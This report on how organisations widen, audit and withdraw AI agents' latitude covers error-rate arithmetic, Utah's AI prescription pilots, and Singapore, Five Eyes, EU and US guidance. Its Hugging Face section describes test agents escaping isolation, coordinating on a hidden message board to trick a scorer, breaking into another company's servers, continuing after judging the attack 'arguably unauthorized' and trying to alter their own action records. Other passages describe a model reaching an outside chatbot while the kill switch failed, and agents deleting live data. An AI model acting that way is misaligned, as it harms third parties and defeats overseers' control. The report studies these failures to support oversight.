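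The comparison also changes for users who want 99% success. By the half-life formula, an agent with a five-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish those tasks in under 40 seconds, and the median Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds. The close match is partly luck, because the formula is unreliable so far from the measured range. But the data that Anthropic reads as excessive caution would also fit users who give agents about as much latitude as the agents' reliability supports.

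How much latitude an agent can handle also seems to depend on who directs it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to 12.

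The experts also got better results. Novices achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passed tests, in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, the people who gave the agent the most to do were apparently also the best at recovering when a session ran into trouble, and a novice who copied their settings could not expect the same results.

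Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for skilled programmers who can test the code they get, but unproven elsewhere. Organisations can also deliberately keep a gap between an agent's capability and its latitude, as ExxonMobil does.

### How harm grows before anyone notices

When an agent develops a fault, the harm depends on how many cases it handles before someone stops it:

loss = cases per hour × hours until the agent stops × loss per error

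Suppose a bad update makes the refund agent get every request wrong. At about 14 requests an hour and $40 per error, the shop loses roughly $556 an hour. The last column of the table shows the remaining loss if every error is a wrong payment, each payment is held for 24 hours, and the shop cancels all held payments when it finds the fault.

| Time until the agent stops | Wrong decisions | Loss | Loss with a 24-hour hold |
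|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | $556 | $0 |
| 8 hours | 111 | about $4,400 | $0 |
| 1 day | 333 | about $13,300 | $0 |
| 1 week | 2,333 | about $93,300 | $80,000 |
| 1 month | 10,000 | $400,000 | about $386,700 |

Software can detect a fault this large without assessing individual refund requests. Suppose the agent normally approves 70% of requests. If it got every decision wrong, it would approve 30%. The shop's software could count approvals in each batch of 40 requests and alert a clerk if there were fewer than 20. This check would catch the fault within six hours more than 99% of the time, and an agent working normally would set off a false alarm about once every seven weeks.

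The same alarm would miss a smaller fault. If the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, it would make about seven extra mistakes a day and the approval rate would barely move. The shop would lose an extra $8,000 a month until someone audited finished refunds and found the problem. After four years, the losses would nearly equal those from a month of total failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

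In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an environment meant to isolate them. The test measured how well models find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had designed its controls to keep the agents off the internet and that agents with different tasks were not meant to communicate, but the agents got round both restrictions.

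Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the software scored answers so that they could trick it. OpenAI's own scoring software didn't include the check they were trying to get past, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

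The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had several chances to act before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
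| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the message board and decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI removes exposed credentials and rebuilds the affected service, then resumes the tests |
| 10–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
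| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible, tells Hugging Face and announces it |

Information about an agent is useful for control only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent and understands why they should. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who ran the evaluation. Yet OpenAI had transcripts detailed enough for outsiders to work out later why individual agents had joined in, and employees had seen warning signs more than seven weeks before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and what it meant.

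OpenAI withdrew the agents' access in early July by removing exposed credentials, but the agents soon found other ways in, and OpenAI could not cancel the accounts of Hugging Face's users. In a separate test on 19 July, Axios reports, another model gained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping those agents would not have prevented it.

OpenAI accepted responsibility only after Hugging Face had found the damage. Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether its safeguards had worked.

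Ordinary deployers make the same assumption about isolation, as PocketOS did with its staging environment, although a refund agent is very unlikely to attack another company and these models were working on a test that asked them to break into software. A deployer that tests forbidden actions before launch should also test forbidden connections, repeat the tests after every change, and stop the agent if any forbidden action or connection succeeds. The deployer should also keep its logs where the agent can't edit them. Some agents in the July incident tried to alter the records of their own actions, although Greenblatt reports that investigators did not see them change the underlying transcripts.

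The incident also suggests giving agents that do legitimate work a safe way to hand back tasks they can't complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI counts "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. The shop can give its refund agent such an exit by accepting "can't decide" as a normal result and passing the request to a clerk.

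### Stopping an agent in time

Quick detection is of little use if the automatic shutdown fails. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models contacted an external chatbot from an environment that was meant to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Over the same period, the shop's faulty refund agent would have made about four wrong decisions before the clerk saw the alert and 35 afterwards.

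OpenAI has since added a central halt system to the safeguards it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The system, called Control Room, covers all the models that run on OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. A shop could copy that last feature by having its payment system block refunds whenever the monitoring software stops responding.

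The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. In July, about nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert, so a faster halt would have made almost no difference without faster detection. In September, a faster halt would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours.

Even the 35 seconds Control Room allows is too long for some actions. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. The Claude Code agent that deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes would have removed about 14,000 of them in 35 seconds. Monitoring can't stop actions like these in time, so the deployer has to rely on access limits and delays. A person with a pause button is fast enough for the refund agent, which handles a request about every four minutes.

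### Agents and employees

Organisations already give people latitude to act without approval. A shop might let a clerk refund up to $100, for example, and supervise the clerk through records, spot checks and a manager. It can supervise an agent the same way, but needs to monitor it more closely.

Agents get through more work than people do before anyone checks it. A clerk who has misread the returns policy makes seven or eight wrong decisions an hour, and a colleague may overhear one of them. If the shop's website went down for a weekend and about 670 requests piled up, the clerk would need 89 hours to decide them all, which leaves plenty of time for someone to spot the misunderstanding. An agent that had misread the policy in the same way could decide them all before the manager opened the first complaint.

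Nobody can deter an agent either. The threat of losing a job won't prevent every honest mistake, but it gives a clerk a reason to double-check an odd request and obey a rule they dislike. OpenAI published reasoning from July in which an agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Developers can train agents to respect limits, but training can also teach agents to ignore them. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended methods.

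An agent can also have many copies that share the same fault. A shop can remove the risk from one clerk's misunderstanding by suspending that clerk, but it has to be able to stop every copy of a faulty agent at once. Copies that communicate can spread a problem further, as they did in July when agents took up goals from one another's messages. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems.

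In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than people. The shop can record everything the agent does, which would be oppressive for a clerk. It can rerun last week's requests to see whether a correction worked, and it can cut the agent's limit from $190 to $50 at any time without a disciplinary meeting. A deployer that gives an agent an employee's discretion should make full use of these advantages.

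### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that developers should not build fully autonomous agents because, as Anthropic summarises it, risk rises with autonomy. Anthropic's data give the argument some support, since human involvement was lowest on the most complex tasks. The events of July also support it, because isolation and monitoring both failed just as the agents were doing the most harm.

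Anthropic doesn't address the paper directly, but its findings suggest that people can give an agent more latitude and still supervise it, because users who approved fewer actions interrupted more often. Anthropic argues that a rule requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from looser rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue also supports its argument.

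The two positions conflict less than they seem to if we separate an agent's reach from its supervision. Stein, Cihon and colleagues make this separation in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* by scoring an agent's code for its impact and for the oversight it allows. Anthropic's reply is a sound argument against requiring approval at every step, but it doesn't justify an agent that nobody can see or stop. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is right for such an agent, because the deployer cannot limit the harm from its next mistake.

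People still disagree about agents that meet all four conditions on paper. Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, and the more an agent is allowed to do, the more damage it can cause before someone finds out. A deployer should therefore practise stopping its agents, and count an agent as monitored only when someone is available to stop it. If the shop has nobody on duty between midnight and eight, its refund agent is unmonitored for a third of the day, however closely the clerks watch it in the afternoon. The agent can still decide requests overnight if the payment system sends no money until a clerk arrives and checks for alerts.

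## When should an agent's latitude be widened or withdrawn?

A deployer should widen an agent's latitude once the agent has a long enough record on the same kind of work, and narrow it as soon as that record no longer reflects how the agent performs. How long the record must be depends on how rare the error is. A few thousand checked cases will show whether a refund agent is accurate enough for routine payments, but no affordable trial can rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

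### From shadow running to sampled audit

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with almost no latitude and gains it in steps. In the first, called shadow running, the agent proposes a decision for every case while people keep doing the work. The shop's clerks would decide each refund for $4, the agent would propose its own decision for 50 cents, and someone would compare the two. Next, the agent issues refunds, but only after a clerk approves each one. Then the shop requires approval only for some refunds, such as those above $190 and those the agent is least sure about. Finally, the agent decides alone within its permissions, and clerks audit a random sample afterwards.

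Shadow running produces the most trustworthy record, as long as the clerks don't see the agent's answer before they decide. Once they start approving the agent's work, their agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct, because reviewers tend to accept plausible suggestions.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out the principle behind these steps. Under this principle, an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with developers using performance data to decide when to relax approvals. The report doesn't specify how well an agent must perform, and it concludes that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

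Each deployer has to decide what record earns an agent more latitude. A useful record covers the same kind of task, done with the same model, tools and instructions, and includes only cases that someone checked closely enough to notice a mistake. Six months without a complaint isn't sufficient evidence, because customers who are overpaid rarely complain.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes a particular error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through n cases without that error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so a deployer that sees one can be fairly confident that p is lower. The limit is where

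(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent cases with no error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Cases with no error | Error rate is below | Time the refund agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 18 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 days |
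| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 30 months |

The 30 months in the last row is too long for the shop to prove its agent safe by watching it. Suppliers release new models every few months, so the shop will probably have replaced its agent's model long before then. For a fault as rare and expensive as the leak of the customer database, the shop has to rely on permissions instead.

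The refund agent gets 2% of requests wrong, so it would make about 60 ordinary errors in 3,000 requests. From that count, the shop could conclude that the error rate is below about 2.5%. The rule of three is for errors the shop hopes never to see, such as a refund to the wrong person. If one of those occurs in 3,000 requests, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the shop can conclude only that the rate is below 0.16%.

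A clean record can also overstate an agent's reliability. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed only 39% of hidden bugs. If reviewers notice errors at that rate, 250 reviews with no error found show only that the true error rate is below about 3%. An agent with a 1.2% error rate has a 5% chance of completing 250 cases without a mistake, so an organisation that restarts the count after every mistake will eventually see a clean run and give the agent more latitude. The organisation should set the number of cases in advance and count every error among them.

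### How many cases to audit

The same arithmetic can be used to work out how large an audit must be. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one instance of an error that affects 1% of cases, the shop has to check about 300 cases at random. For an error that affects one case in 1,000, it has to check about 3,000, nearly a third of the month's requests. Random audits are therefore much better at finding common errors than rare ones.

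Detecting a rise in a known error rate takes a different calculation. Suppose the shop audits 150 refund decisions a month. It should find about three errors at the normal rate of 2%, and about six if the rate doubles. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will notice the doubling in only about 39% of months. If it audits 500 decisions and investigates at 16 or more errors, it will notice the doubling in about 85% of months, and it will investigate an agent whose error rate is still 2% about once every 21 months.

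Having clerks decide the 500 audited cases afresh each month, at $4 each, costs $24,000 a year. A doubled error rate costs the shop an extra $8,000 a month, so the audit pays for itself if it ends one such fault a year three months sooner. A shop that expects fewer faults, or has other ways to find them, could reasonably check fewer cases.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has published unusually detailed rules for giving an AI system latitude in stages. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company while it collects evidence. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, excluding controlled substances. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, and every renewal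 for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement's review plan lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. A second company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires its AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

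These samples are small for the thresholds they test. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.7%, and nine in 1,000 with a rate as high as 1.6%. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about one chance in eight of passing the first stage. The second stage makes up for some of this because its test is larger and stricter. But in that stage, patients may already have the medicine when a doctor finds the mistake.

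Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months, based on data from Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Both figures are below Legion's 98% threshold, though that threshold doesn't apply to Doctronic. The 97% figure is flattering because doctors sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, which could only raise the agreement rate.

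People also disagree with each other. If the shop's clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, independently, a clerk and the agent will disagree on about 3% of requests, while two clerks will disagree on about 2%. A shop that counted every disagreement as the agent's mistake would overestimate its error rate by half. To account for this, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside a measured rate of disagreement between people. It also expects them to publish the date of each phase change and the results that justified it.

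Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began. The pilot's term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes any continuation as a new decision. However long a company has been in a phase, it can advance only if it meets the benchmark and the Office approves.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one. That is a fair reason to continue phase one if the doctors catch the errors, but it doesn't help the state decide when to begin phase two. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports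 Michelle Mello's criticism that little was known about the system's performance and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as at most "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about severity, but applying the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the incident rate also requires the number of renewals.

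The number of cases reviewed in the next phase matters for the same reason. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but under the draft agreement doctors review them all. With 1,000 patients, finding no errors in a full review would put the error rate below 0.3%, while finding none in a 10% sample would only put it below 3%.

### A good record on easy cases

An agent can earn latitude on easy work and then fail at hard work. Doctronic's application to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. On prescription renewals, the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of its recommendations. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the rates can't be compared precisely. But a regulator that had relied on the first figure would have expected doctors to disagree in one case in 125,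 and they disagreed with about one renewal recommendation in 11.

When an agent hands difficult cases to people, its record covers less than it seems to. The 91% covers only renewals that the AI recommended. Doctors judged 31% of the referrals it made on clinical grounds "overly cautious", and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the AI has no record of approving those additional cases correctly. To discourage companies from tuning too far, Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from referring fewer cases to doctors.

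The best answer to the objection is to grant latitude task by task, so that a good record on one kind of case doesn't widen the agent's latitude on another. Utah originally let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total. That averages 1.3 prescriptions for each of the 191 drugs on the list, and a few common medicines could have made up most of the sample. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. It has also taken two drugs off the list.

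Prescriptions are easier to count than patients, but counting them can overstate the evidence when the same patients keep coming back. Doctronic says many do, often for a second or third medicine. If 250 prescriptions went to only 100 patients and the AI's mistakes came from misunderstanding a patient's history, finding no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 3%, rather than below 1.2%.

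Utah has applied the same approach to new kinds of work. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. A good record on renewals therefore didn't let a system skip the first stage for diagnosis, though it may have made the state readier to approve the new use. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warns that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to far wider use than anyone first planned.

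Companies can divide office work in the same way. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes two examples from the Singapore government's guidance. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT support agent's requests by severity, reversibility and how easily a person can oversee them. The agent resets passwords on its own, subject to a biweekly audit. It proposes fixes for moderately severe problems and waits for approval, and it can't act on requests to change someone's permissions. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, with no external tools. It used that period to build logging and monitoring for a wider launch. Neither example includes an error rate at which an agent would get more or less latitude on a task.

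Setting latitude task by task takes longer, because each task needs its own sample. If the shop gets 500 gift-card orders a month, collecting 3,000 would take six months. For a category with 20 requests a month, it would take more than 12 years. The shop can leave such a category on approval forever, since reviewing 20 requests costs $60 a month.

Some hard cases can't be identified in advance. Ordinary software can recognise a gift card, a large amount or a new returns policy before the agent decides, but not a misleading photo or an unusual promise from a manager. Any category the shop creates will therefore contain some cases that are harder than the agent's record in that category suggests. This is a reason to keep auditing after the shop widens the agent's latitude, and to keep the permissions that limit the damage from a single mistake.

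### What should trigger a withdrawal?

A regulator can withdraw part of a machine's latitude and leave the rest. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

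Suppose also that, over millions of miles, the taxis have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If they are also safer on freeways, the ban would send some passengers back to more dangerous drivers. But closed roads make up so few of those miles that the average is weak evidence of how safely the taxis handle them, and a regulator that waited for crashes there would act too late. Banning the taxis only from freeways limits the loss of safety on other roads.

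The shop can write its own triggers before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running.

| Trigger | What the shop does at once | How the agent regains its latitude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends its budget of 200 errors a month | Lowers the limit for refunds without approval from $190 to $50 | Someone finds the cause, and the next audit is within budget |
| The supplier changes the model | Returns to shadow running | The new model passes a test on past requests, then a short period of full approval |
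| The agent gets a new tool | Requires approval each time it uses that tool | A clean run with the tool, longer if a mistake would do more harm |
| A severe near miss, such as a refund to another customer's card that the payment program blocks | Stops that kind of action | Someone explains the failure and fixes it, and a new count starts from zero |

Near misses deserve as much attention as losses. If the payment program blocks an agent's refund to the wrong card, the shop loses nothing this time, but the agent no longer has a clean record on that kind of error.

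Deployers will most often need to reassess an agent's latitude when its model changes. The old record comes from a different system, and an upgrade can make an agent better on average but worse on some cases. Reassessment doesn't have to take months. The shop can rerun 3,000 past requests through the new model for $1,500 and check which decisions changed. If 90 did, clerks can decide those cases afresh for $360. This will miss mistakes that both models make, which are common, and it can't test how the new model would handle a conversation with a customer. So clerks should still approve the new model's first few hundred live decisions.

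Withdrawing latitude also requires staff. If every refund needed approval again, clerks would have to review about 333 requests a day, which would take 33 hours of their time and cost $1,000. A shop with one spare clerk couldn't do this, and its staff would be tempted to ignore the alarm. Lowering the refund limit is easier because clerks would review only the larger refunds.

It makes sense to let software narrow an agent's latitude but require a person to widen it. A false alarm means a few days of extra reviews for the shop, but a missed fault can do much more harm. Bengio and colleagues describe guidance from Amazon's cloud business that systems should automatically reduce their autonomy after a security event. The consultancy Gartner recommends circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it crosses a set threshold.

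Gartner also forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in live use. IT-Online's May 2026 report of the forecast gives no supporting data, and Gartner sells advice on this kind of problem. Gartner's explanation is more useful than the figure. Its analyst Shiva Varma says companies treat agents as "either locked down or fully trusted", which leaves them no intermediate step to take when something goes wrong.

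Demoting an agent can also be a sign that the checks work, if an audit prompted it before customers suffered. An agent that has caused no trouble for a year is harder to handle, because nobody has a reason to look at it again. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months and lapse unless the state extends them, which it may do twice. The shop could copy this by having the $190 limit return to $50 on a fixed date unless the responsible manager has read the latest audit and renewed the higher limit.

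## What do law and official guidance require, and who answers for the errors?

The deployer usually answers for an agent's errors, whether or not it expected them. Governments tell deployers to keep people in charge of important actions but rarely specify how many mistakes are too many, so deployers have to set their own limits.

### Five governments advise low-risk tasks only

Some of the most cautious advice comes from six security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They said that until standards and tests for agents mature, deployers should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggested checking whether a low-value task could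 be dropped instead of automated.

People, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want agents to stop and ask when they are uncertain, which depends on the agent's judgement. The two rules are compatible if an agent can ask for extra approvals but never skip a required one. The refund agent could ask a clerk about an odd $30 claim, but it could not approve a $300 claim on its own, however obvious the claim seemed.

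The low-risk rule is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and for high-stakes ones they want several agents to agree and a person to approve. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for these safeguards.

The agencies may expect organisations to give agents riskier work than the guidance advises. The guidance begins by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. A low-risk task can also bring an agent within reach of a dangerous action, as a routine job did at PocketOS, and the agencies want to stop agents from moving into riskier work on their own. That explains the limits on access but not the credentials for high-impact actions, which are useful only if agents are going to take such actions.

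The agencies don't define "low-risk" or give an acceptable error rate, so the guidance doesn't settle whether the refund agent's task qualifies. A strict reader would rule the agent out because it pays out money and reads customers' personal data. The shop could reply that it has made the task low-risk by limiting the agent to one order at a time, capping its payments and holding each payment for 24 hours.

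### Singapore's framework

Singapore is more willing to let agents do consequential work. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions: organisations should assess and limit the risks upfront, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and tests in place, and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable".

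IMDA suggests human-approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own, for example for purchases above a certain amount. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

The list of irreversible actions includes "making payments". If the shop took this literally, a clerk would have to approve every refund. If the refund agent grants 70% of requests, those approvals would cost the shop $21,000 a month, about two-thirds of what the agent saves. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop's $190 limit is consistent with the framework.

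IMDA acknowledges that some risk always remains after an organisation has chosen a suitable task and put limits on the agent. The organisation has to decide whether that risk is tolerable. IMDA lists factors to consider, including how much error is acceptable in the field and whether the agent's actions can be undone, but does not set a maximum error rate.

The May update also covers automation bias in more detail. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, organisations should now monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are approving without looking. The rate alone can't prove this, as with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, so the shop would still need to plant known errors.

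A deployer can vary its checkpoints, as the Chinese technology company Tencent does with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent needs no permission to read files. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks for approval again, even if the user has already approved that type of command. It also explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them.

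Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, gives its agents much less latitude. They read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and they can't decide whether to accept a client. Staff check the figures partway through and approve the final memo.

Both companies supplied their own accounts, and neither includes an error rate or the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. The accounts are useful as descriptions of how the checkpoints are designed, but they don't show that the checkpoints work.

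### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of this advice into law, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems companies use to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They also include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must allow the people in charge to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection because trained reviewers readily accept plausible mistakes, and the article doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

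Article 26 covers deployers, who must:

- follow the developer's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities if it may present a serious enough risk
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace.

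A clerk does not have the authority the article requires if they need a director's permission to stop an agent from rejecting good job applicants.

The refund agent is probably outside both articles, because deciding ordinary refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A separate rule requires developers to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A general office agent could become high-risk if the shop used it to rank job applicants. Article 25 could then treat the shop as the system's developer, because the shop would have changed the agent's purpose. In that case, the shop would have to meet the developer's duties under Article 14 as well as the deployer's under Article 26.

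Some minor uses are exempt. An agent that only sorts incoming applications by type may not be high-risk, since it performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, as an agent that scores applicants would.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a deployer can use the two articles as a plan for its oversight, but it cannot be fined for breaching them alone. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and discrimination.

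### US bank regulators and NIST

The US government now officially calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term. Recent US documents on "SI agents" therefore cover ordinary AI agents, including ones that issue refunds.

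In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced older guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they will when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

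In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners to evaluate how banks use AI, including agents, in their normal business. It covers uses such as lending decisions, payments and customer service (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to consider each system's permitted uses, testing, suppliers and human controls. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

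State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own version. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Both publications are for examiners, but a bank can use them to work out what evidence it should have ready before it gives an agent more latitude.

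NIST is still developing standards for agents. In February, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans for industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST has also proposed two sets of security controls, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. As of 20 October, the draft outline it offered for download was for predictive AI, not agents.

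NIST's advice on identity is further along. In August, *Back to the Future* told companies to give each agent its own identity and narrow access, instead of an employee's login. It also warned that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approval is meant to provide. One remedy NIST points to is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

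NIST's warning complicates the Five Eyes advice to have a person approve every action where a mistake would have serious consequences. A deployer can follow both by first removing any access the agent doesn't need, which leaves fewer such actions to approve.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on who answers for an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline did not give the reduction after travel and refused his claim, though it admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading.

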